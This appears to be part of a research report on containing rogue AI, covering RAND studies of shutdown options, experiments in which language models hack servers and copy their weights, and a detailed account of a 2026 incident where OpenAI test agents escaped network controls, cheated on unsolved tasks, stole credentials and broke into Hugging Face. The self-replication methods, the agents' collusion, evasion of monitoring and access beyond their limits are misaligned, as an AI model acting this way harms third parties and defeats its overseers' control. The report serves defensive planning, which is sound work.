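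### Global shutdowns and planning ahead

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures that the United States might take alone if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. It leaves out local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, though it says they are probably critical to an overall strategy.

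The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, the damage to power grids could be enormous, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

The second is to shut down the internet. The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another target is the system that translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine are based in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting more than a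 thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables would be even harder. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

Vermeer's third measure is to release other AI tools that spread by themselves. Some would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative. It would go much further than the FBI's tested commands to delete one known file, because it would mean breaking into a vast number of private machines, including healthy ones, with software that might itself get out of control.

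Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare coordinated local, national and regional responses in advance. Where the targets are known, cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. This is a reason to take rings seriously, since they are most useful while an outbreak is still small enough to locate. But the study did not examine rings, so it provides little evidence about how well they would work.

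The other RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), deals with the earlier stages. It found that governments and companies had no common way of recognising a loss-of-control incident and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition, mandatory reporting, better tracking of computing resources, and regular drills. It also recommends that developers prepare quick, flexible containment measures, and warns that ordinary security tools may not be enough. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

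The missing threshold matters more for a ring than for a single shutdown, because a mistake affects people who had no part in the decision. If an official wrongly disconnects a hundred neighbouring computers, their owners lose the same few hours of work that a company would lose by wrongly pausing its own agent.

### Whether governments need faster powers

The FBI's response to the Exchange server attacks shows why speed matters. It came 42 days after Microsoft disclosed them. In that time, a population of rogue copies that doubled every three days would double 14 times. It would double five times even in the 15 days that the AI Kill Switch Act would give companies to report an incident.

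But courts may not have caused the delay. Owners spent much of those six weeks cleaning their own servers, which made the FBI's task far smaller. In the PlugX case, the FBI spent months identifying infected machines before it deleted anything. A faster legal procedure would have saved little time in either case, but it would help more against a rogue copy if a cloud provider could list the copy's neighbours in minutes, because approval might then become the slowest step.

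Haste has also caused harm. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. The department either did not know about this limit or did not consider it. It lifted the controls later that month. A judge's approval would not necessarily have prevented the problem. A court approved Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains in advance, and the seizure still cut off innocent customers.

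Deliberate abuse is harder to judge because nobody has used these powers yet. A secret order like those in the British bill would be difficult to challenge because the supplier might never learn of it. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss of control has no minimum level of harm, so an official hostile to a company could use a fairly ordinary malfunction as a pretext. The requirement that orders be proportionate offers some protection, but the company would be shut down while it argued that the order was disproportionate. A rogue copy could also exploit automatic powers by planting false signs of infection on machines to get them switched off.

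The rate of false alarms matters at least as much as the legal procedure. Suppose each alarm leads officials to disconnect 200 neighbouring machines while they investigate, at a cost of $500 per machine per hour, and one alarm in ten is real. For each real copy, nine false alarms cost innocent owners $900,000 for every hour the investigations last. Disconnecting first is worthwhile only if an hour's delay with a real copy would do more harm than that. If half the alarms were real, the figure would be $100,000.

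Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too quickly for people to follow, and deliberate, authorised escalation against an AI that resists human control. A rogue copy would usually fall under the second, slower procedure, even though a spreading copy leaves the least time to act. It may be better to divide the powers by how easily officials can undo the measure. They can reconnect an isolated machine within minutes of finding a mistake, so a provider or agency could reasonably isolate neighbouring machines for a few hours before anyone reviews the decision. Wiping a machine can permanently destroy data, and there is usually time to ask a judge once the machine is offline.

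Gruetzemacher also warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts defenders back where they started, and that copies could lie dormant on other devices. Isolation planned for a few hours may therefore last days, so a power to isolate machines quickly needs a time limit that officials can extend only by producing evidence. British farmers whose healthy animals were under restrictions in 2001 received no compensation. Paying owners for each hour their machines are disconnected would help, partly because it would give the government a reason to finish its inspections quickly.

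Faster legal powers at home would not cover copies abroad. The US warrants for PlugX covered only American computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that clean-ups in ten other countries required a separate legal framework and sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 internet addresses. Police had months to arrange this, but if the number of rogue AI copies doubled every few days, they would need the legal framework in place before the outbreak started.

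## How fast AI models copy themselves in experiments

How quickly governments and providers need to act depends on how fast rogue copies multiply. Two teams published detailed measurements of that speed in 2026. In one experiment, an AI model took less than an hour per server to break in and start a working copy of itself. In the other, an AI-driven worm took about five days to reach half of a small network. Both teams made their targets easy to break into, so these speeds apply to copies that meet little resistance.

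### Copies that made further copies

Air, Volkov and colleagues ran the faster experiment at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, and described it in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave a model a single prompt and the address of a vulnerable server. The model had to break in, copy a set of weights onto the server and start a new instance there. A run counted as a success if the new instance answered requests.

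| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% |

The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download their weights. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions. Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights on their own servers, so these models copied a Qwen model instead.

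These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so only 7% of all its runs produced a working copy. Excluding refusals is reasonable for a worst-case estimate, since rewording the prompt often avoided them and retraining can remove them from a public model. But refusals could slow a real outbreak, because each new copy could also refuse to continue.

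The main obstacle for the public models came after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but then often failed to find or transfer its own files. Air and colleagues attribute most of these later failures to transfers timing out or the model running out of room for the text it was working with. Better supporting software could probably fix both problems, so these models may be able to succeed more often than they did in the experiments.

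The team also tested whether copies could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine without human help. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. A model with a 33% chance per hop would complete all three about once in 28 tries, so this run shows that such a chain is possible, but not typical. In other tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of second hops and 6% of third hops. The targets differed from hop to hop, so it is unclear whether the copies had become less capable.

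### How many copies there could be after a day

A simple formula turns these results into a rate of growth. Suppose that every copy attacks one new host at a time, that each attempt takes a time τ, and that it succeeds with probability p. If p is 0.33, 100 copies become 133 after one round of attempts and about 177 after two. Starting from one copy, the average number after a time t is

N = (1 + p)^(t/τ).

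The table uses 54 minutes for τ in every row, although Air and colleagues measured that time only with Qwen3.6-27B. The last column shows how quickly defenders would have to remove the average copy to make the outbreak shrink. A copy that runs for time d makes d/τ attempts and so produces p × d/τ new copies, which means R is below 1 only if d is shorter than τ/p.

| Chance of success per attempt | Copies after 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 24 hours | Removal deadline |
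|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 1.9 | 52 | 7.4 million | 67 minutes |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 1.4 | 6.7 | 2,000 | 2.7 hours |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first hop) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 103 | 4.7 hours |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third hop) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 15 hours |

No model in the experiment could have spread as the top row describes. Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B, so those copies would have continued at Qwen's rate of 19% or less. The row is relevant to a public model as skilled as Opus 4.6, and Air and colleagues use the result that way.

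The one-day figures also depend heavily on τ. Air and colleagues give a range of 30 to 60 minutes per replication. With p at 0.33, the formula gives about 940 copies after a day at 60 minutes per attempt and about 880,000 at 30 minutes. With p at 0.81 and 45 minutes per attempt, it gives about 13,000 copies after twelve hours. All these figures assume unlimited targets, no removals, and failures that happen by chance, but a copy that fails against a well-defended server will probably keep failing against it.

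The first six hours are therefore a better guide for planning than the full day. Even at 81%, defenders face about two copies if they respond within an hour and about 50 if they respond after six. Defenders using a ring have less time than the last column suggests, because they have to reach infected neighbours before those neighbours infect others, and a new copy could finish its first attempt within an hour.

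### A slower worm on a varied network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave their AI less information about its targets but more specialised tools. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and household-type devices. Every machine had at least one security weakness, but the team did not tell the worm which machines existed or what their weaknesses were. The worm ran on a public model small enough for a single accelerator. Software the team built around the model supplied advice on attacks and did much of the work of installing the worm on a new machine.

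The team released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, but only in two runs. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. It might have taken longer if it hadn't had plenty of computing power from the start.

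Unlike in the formula, growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. About 44% of attacks succeeded and 88% of those led to an installation, so p was about 0.39. For infections to reach half the network in five days, τ would have to be about 14 hours. With those values, the formula predicts about 55 infections by the end of the week, more than the number of machines in the network. A steady rate of about one new machine every seven hours gives 23, much closer to the actual average. At that rate, defenders would usually find no new infections after an hour, at most one after six hours and about three after a day.

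This is probably partly because all the worm's installations in a run shared accelerators that could handle about ten requests at once, so each new installation added another attacker but no computing capacity. In the Palisade experiment, every new copy had its own accelerator. Exponential growth is therefore more plausible for complete copies on powerful servers than for many small programs that share a few accelerators.

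A machine that resisted one attack could still be infected later, because other installations of the worm could try a different approach. They could also reinfect a machine that defenders had wiped without fixing the weakness, so wiping alone would achieve little while any part of the worm was still running nearby.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, so Guan and colleagues confirmed each infection by examining the machines directly rather than trusting the worm's logs. Defenders who inspect computers near a rogue copy would also need checks that the copy cannot alter.

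### Whether removing the accelerators would stop the rest

Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have accelerators. Installations on the other machines had no model weights and had to send queries to a machine running the model. Most of the 20 infected machines therefore did not hold complete rogue copies, and their installations could not have worked without access to a model elsewhere.

This suggests a much smaller ring. The worm took control of 70% of machines, and at that rate it would control 3.5 of the five with accelerators. In a separate test with real accelerators, it set up a working model in 69% of attempts when it already had full access. The whole infection would then depend on two or three machines, and isolating all five would affect far fewer owners than shutting down 33.

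Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralise the worm, because the others would redirect their requests. That cannot be true if the subset includes every machine that runs the model, and nobody tested the claim. In the main runs, the model ran on a pool of accelerators outside the network, and every request travelled back through the chain of infections to the first attacking machine. Disconnecting that machine would have cut off all the others from the model, but only because the researchers had set up the test this way.

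In a real outbreak, defenders would have to isolate all the accelerators at nearly the same time, including any on other networks. The worm's design assumes that it already controls some accelerators elsewhere when it arrives. Guan and colleagues point out that a future worm could steal access keys for commercial AI services and then need no accelerator of its own. The programs on the other machines would also remain and could resume once they found a model, much as McColo's spam bots resumed when their controllers briefly returned. Isolating the accelerators would give defenders time to clean the remaining machines, which could stay on if defenders blocked their connections to outside models.

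The worm could also spread unusually easily on the test network because every machine could reach every other. In answers published with the paper, Guan and colleagues say that even basic division of the network into separate sections would substantially limit the worm. An organisation could divide its network before any outbreak, without shutting anything down.

### How fast networks had to react to earlier worms

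*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less new than it seems. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 360,000 servers in less than 14 hours by exploiting a single software flaw. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly networks would have had to react to keep such a worm from infecting 1% or more of vulnerable machines.

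To contain the worm by blocking the address of each infected machine, networks had to act within about 20 minutes of its infection. If they instead recognised the worm's traffic and filtered it out everywhere, they had about two hours from the start of the outbreak. With faster worms, they had only minutes. The filters also had to cover nearly all the paths across the internet, which no single company or government could arrange.

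AI copies give defenders more time per machine than Code Red did. The removal deadlines in the table above range from about one to 15 hours, compared with 20 minutes for Code Red, although the two calculations use slightly different standards of success. But filtering would be harder, because Code Red sent the same attack to every target, while the Palisade agents used several methods to transfer the weights and set up each copy differently. The Toronto worm left recognisable traces, such as unusual connections and reused passwords, but its designers had deliberately given it no means of hiding. If a copy hides, defenders may have to find infected machines one at a time, which makes it more important to know where to look first.

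### Small models on household devices

Zhou and Freeman's study of small models is less informative about speed because its doubling time of days is an estimate. If copies doubled every three days, one would become about five after a week and a thousand after a month. The outbreak would shrink if owners cleaned the average device within three days, but few people would notice a television box running slowly.

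Zhou and Freeman tested the steps of replication separately. A model with nine billion parameters set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the other steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. A larger model, GLM-5.2, could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. Saxton reports that it reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials.

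Critics say this was not self-replication because the model in control was running somewhere else, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). This is a strong objection to calling the result a demonstration. The tests show that an AI can find its way around unfamiliar devices, which an ordinary worm cannot do unless its author has prepared for them, but not that a model small enough to run on those devices can do the same.

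### Which objections still hold

The security researcher Rohlf judged in *AI Replication* (October 2024) that AI systems were extremely unlikely to spread by themselves in the short to medium term. No model could yet exploit software well enough, and models needed particular accelerators. Worms had also become rarer, partly because software was more varied, owners installed patches sooner and attackers preferred to keep valuable flaws for quieter uses. When the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, it found that the five leading models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

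The claim about ability has weakened most. Public models can now break into a simple server and copy themselves, and the Toronto worm could handle varied software because it devised a new attack for each machine. Faster patching also offers less protection than it used to. The Toronto team included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. When given the published descriptions of those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Human attackers were just as quick with one of the flaws, exploiting it within ten hours of its disclosure.

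The weakness of the test defences is still a good objection. Neither team's targets had intrusion detection or other active defences, and Palisade's servers stored login details where real servers rarely keep them. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the main obstacle to a highly destructive worm is finding a flaw in widely used software that gives an attacker full control without any action by the user. In their small survey, the median expert expected AI to help moderately skilled hackers find such flaws by 2031, and the median professional-standard forecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Such a flaw would make p high even on well-maintained machines.

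Accelerators are still scarce, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers that have suitable accelerators. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre accelerators in four years. If each copy needed one accelerator and copies could take over one in every 10,000 of 15 million, the outbreak would stop at 1,500 copies. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate, the formula gives 1,500 copies after about 23 hours, so the supply of targets would matter more than speed after the first day.

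This limit is loosening as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more reliably than Qwen3.5-122B and needed one accelerator instead of two. It is small enough to run on some high-end home computers. The Toronto worm could also use machines without an accelerator, as long as it controlled a few that had one.

The objection most useful to defenders is that copying a model requires a large transfer. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. That should stand out in an office or a home, but such transfers happen all the time in a data centre that serves AI companies. Smaller models also need less data. Some Palisade agents chose to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the infected machine. The new host would then show a download from a reputable site, and a search for large transfers between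 neighbouring machines would miss it.

Defenders also have to detect the copies before they can respond. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Even with a success rate of only 6%, the formula gives more than five million copies after ten days, so a real outbreak would run out of reachable targets long before anyone drew a ring. Automatic alerts for unexpected model software or accelerator use could shorten that delay, particularly on machines not meant to run models.

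There is much less evidence from outside laboratories. Guan and colleagues describe a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six points. That campaign and the July 2026 breach show that AI agents can get into real systems, but neither is known to have involved copying weights. The Toronto worm has never run outside its test network. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025. The first outbreak could therefore easily be deliberate, started by a person using a public model that no developer can switch off.

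## How OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the July 2026 agent breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July with the help of credentials they found online, and copied some private data related to their test. The agents were running on OpenAI's own machines, where OpenAI could stop any of them, and were not escaped copies of the weights. OpenAI still needed two attempts to contain them, and 24 days passed between its first shutdown on 5 July and its last on 29 July.

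### Clearing one service in early July

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but many of them shared Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on it, and some found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed signs of both in late May, but that the leaders of the July response did not know about the notes.

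On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They saw agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. When staff investigated the next day, they found that agents had gained administrator access, which the agents had held since 26 June.

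OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July it brought a rebuilt server online, blocked the vulnerable functions and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential that agents had misused. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), less than three days after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message channel by that afternoon.

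### Why clearing one server did not hold

OpenAI had removed the message board where the agents met, but they still had reasons to meet. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands more agents in ExploitGym experiments that started on 8 July.

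With so many agents, even a small chance per agent makes it likely that at least one will find a new channel. Suppose OpenAI launches 20,000 agents, 22% of them get an unsolved task, and each of those has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a new way to leave messages. The chance that all 4,400 fail is about 1%. If better security cut each agent's chance to one in 6,000, there would still be about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. One success was enough, because more than 50 agents found the new board within hours of its first message.

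The main model had also been in training while the earlier message board and internet route existed. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. Rebuilding a server could not remove what the model had learned, so the model could start every new run with the same habits.

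OpenAI had patched the Artifactory flaw it knew about, but the agents could still reach Artifactory, and it had other flaws. Patching is an imperfect substitute for vaccination because it fixes only known flaws.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents had broken in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. The first command that agents are known to have run on Hugging Face's servers came on a Saturday, and the last action that investigators recovered came about 46 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

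As a precaution, Hugging Face also began replacing more secrets than those it knew were stolen, and it advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Most users turned out to have been in little danger. According to the company's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. But the advice was reasonable while Hugging Face was still finding out what the agents had taken, because a stolen token works until somebody revokes it.

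Hugging Face's harshest measure was to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images (saved copies of a machine's software). The agents had scattered code from their test across the servers, and staff could not tell it from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. This account is by Rob Lee, who co-wrote a review of the breach for the Cloud Security Alliance, and was published by the security training organisation SANS. Staff rebuilt any machine they had doubts about, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. It is unclear how many of the rebuilt machines the agents had taken over.

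This was a preemptive cull, and it was sensible because inspection was unreliable and servers were easy to replace. A company with clean images loses some working time when it wipes a healthy server, while a farmer may need years to replace a healthy herd.

Better inspection might have spared some machines. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a public model it could run itself, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Some of the work was easier because the agents had left the keys to files they had encrypted.

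The agents had taken over a machine outside both companies and used it as a base, and investigators recovered part of the agents' logs from it. Those logs helped Hugging Face reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's own records would not have shown what the agents did outside its systems.

### Access regained through leftover keys

OpenAI still had not noticed that its agents were out of control. On 13 July they had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. They left key material and code for using it where anyone with access to the server could read them without logging in. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found this material during a separate test run. They used it to make a new administrator token and regained control of the server.

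The later agents did not need the earlier ones to be running. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the runs behind the Hugging Face attack had ended by the morning of 12 July. A count of active attackers would therefore have made the outbreak seem to be shrinking, even though the data left in storage was enough to restart it.

Defenders therefore have to deal with whatever an infected machine could read, as well as the machine itself. Searching storage for stolen keys may miss some, particularly if an agent has encrypted them or split them into pieces. Replacing the keys is more reliable because it makes every copy useless, even those nobody finds. But, as with changing passwords, it helps only once the intruder has lost access.

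The list of keys can also grow quickly. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert that day. Each secret might have given access to another system, so one compromised machine could have hundreds of neighbours through shared credentials.

### How stolen credentials linked the two investigations

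On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Neither company had yet connected the attack to OpenAI's tests.

Two days later, the monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to an account with another company where the agents had stored stolen data. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

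The match alone did not prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same credential. But Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and together these made the connection hard to doubt.

Each company had found one end of the breach, and the credentials linked the two. Companies could find such links sooner by exchanging coded fingerprints of the credentials they revoke, which would let them compare lists without revealing the credentials. In this case, though, OpenAI would have had little to compare before 19 July because it had not started looking.

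### The second response

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July (UTC). Early on 20 July, it terminated six pods (units in which a cluster runs programs) that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had set up. It wiped and reinstalled the machines known to be compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It also blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, blocked all outbound network access from workloads in that research environment. It later removed Artifactory from the environment.

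By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of internal research models involved in the breach, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the main model and the models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop if the earlier reports were correct. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) from the same family.

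The table sorts both companies' measures by type and shows which kind of adjacency each one followed.

| Measure | Type of response | Adjacency |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes pods, accounts, repositories and compromised machines | Removing cases | None needed |
| OpenAI withdraws the shared credential from new workloads | Hardening neighbours | Credential |
| OpenAI blocks Artifactory's vulnerable functions | Hardening neighbours | Software flaw |
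| OpenAI denies outbound access | Isolating neighbours | Network |
| OpenAI rebuilds the whole cluster | Removing cases and culling neighbours | Network |
| OpenAI blocks ExploitGym everywhere | Culling neighbours | Task |
| OpenAI shuts down the model family and derived models | Culling neighbours | Model family |
| Hugging Face replaces secrets as a precaution | Hardening neighbours | Credential |
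| Hugging Face advises all users to replace tokens | Hardening neighbours | Provider |
| Hugging Face rebuilds any machine in doubt | Culling neighbours | Network |

In early July, OpenAI used only removal and hardening. The second response added isolation and culling, and covered more kinds of adjacency. No further intrusion by these agents has come to light since, but OpenAI took so many measures at once that nobody can say which were necessary.

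Blocking ExploitGym was probably one of the measures that achieved the most for the least loss. A shared task can cause the same trouble in agents that have had no contact with each other, much as contaminated food can sicken people who have never met. OpenAI lost the results of one test and removed the source of nearly all the tasks that agents had been trying to cheat on.

### Model family as a basis for shutdown

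The case for shutting down the whole family is that its members probably shared the habits that caused the breach. The main model was responsible for most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), a short post with the same title as the full investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. The behavior also spread between agents, and more than 90% of the 533 active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face quickly joined in. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part, but they were too few to stop the attack.

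However, model family did not identify every agent involved. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July came from a different model, related to OpenAI's next release, Astra. A shared server and leftover keys linked them to the earlier agents, and it is unclear whether the family shutdown covered them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a broader pause that did cover such cases. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in the research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access.

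The way a model is run can affect its behavior as much as the model family it belongs to. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. This supports OpenAI's decision to leave GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers, although the company ran the test itself and called some of the results preliminary. The findings also suggest that running agents more securely could replace shutting down model families in some cases.

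The checkpoint found on 29 July shows how hard it is to list every neighbour. OpenAI had created every member of the family and controlled the machines they ran on, but it missed one for six days after staff reported the shutdown complete. That checkpoint was little used, so the delay probably did no harm. An outsider trying to list the copies of a stolen model would almost certainly miss more.

### Where the time went

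The companies took far longer to notice the problem than to act on it. The table gives dates in UTC, and the date Hugging Face noticed the problem is approximate.

| What the agents did | Began | Noticed | First effective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for each other | 12 May | Late May, by a team outside the July response | 5 July |
| Held administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | 5 July |
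| Regained internet access | 8 July | 19–20 July | 19–20 July |
| Ran commands at Hugging Face | 11 July | About 13 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | About 13 July |

Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The delay gave agents time to take over OpenAI's own research cluster, but it did not prolong the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had contained its side of the attack by then.

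The alert that started the second response came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of the machine Artifactory ran on and created another administrator account. That would be a quick response to an ordinary intrusion, but it was slow against these agents. OpenAI later introduced a 30-minute rule, which would have left the agents much less time if staff had applied it to this alert.

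The least disruptive time to intervene was 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems. Pausing the test would have delayed OpenAI's results but done little other harm. It would have given investigators time to find the administrator access, though it would not have solved the problem by itself, since later runs would have contained the same unsolved tasks.

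Agents may also learn from how defenders respond. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board set up automatic monitors that reported when batches of their containers had restarted. They also recruited agents near the end of their runs to crash or submit their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Such monitors could also reveal a gradual shutdown, although these restarts were not an attempt to contain the agents.

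### What METR and Redwood could check

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They could establish from these how the agents cooperated and why they attacked. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

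They could not assess the containment. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the intrusion, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

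The figures for the second response, such as the 311 repositories and 22 accounts, therefore come from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI's side had hired it. Hugging Face independently confirmed the matching credentials, so the evidence linking the two incidents is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI removed every foothold. The checkpoint found on 29 July is a reason not to assume it did.

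### Why the collateral damage was small

OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or product availability. The disruption was mainly to its own research. It examined paused workloads one at a time before resuming them, stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI describes the cost and delays as "great" but gives no figure. It took some of these measures in response to Astra's hacking ability rather than the breach.

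The damage stayed small partly because OpenAI was culling its own machines. It did not have to trace owners, persuade them or go to court, as Britain's agriculture ministry had to in 2001, and no one could claim compensation. It could also undo much of what it did because it had moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage instead of destroying them.

Shutting down the main model affected few people, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it and the company had never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, had paying customers, who would have lost access if OpenAI had shut down every instance because of agents responsible for about 5% of the activity.

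An owner who bears all the losses from a shutdown has good reason to avoid an unnecessary one, but may also wait too long, because if the test continues, the owner keeps the results while outsiders share the risk. This may have influenced the decision to continue on 27 June, though the staff may simply have misjudged the danger. Hugging Face bore part of the harm from that delay when it later rebuilt a third of its infrastructure.

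Hugging Face's users lost time too, though nobody seems to have measured how much. If 100,000 of them each spent ten minutes replacing their tokens, they lost about 17,000 hours in total. Some would also have had to repair programs that relied on the old tokens. Spread over so many people, this was a modest burden for closing off stolen tokens, but it fell on people who had no part in OpenAI's test.

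## A worked example of a ring around one rogue copy in a cloud

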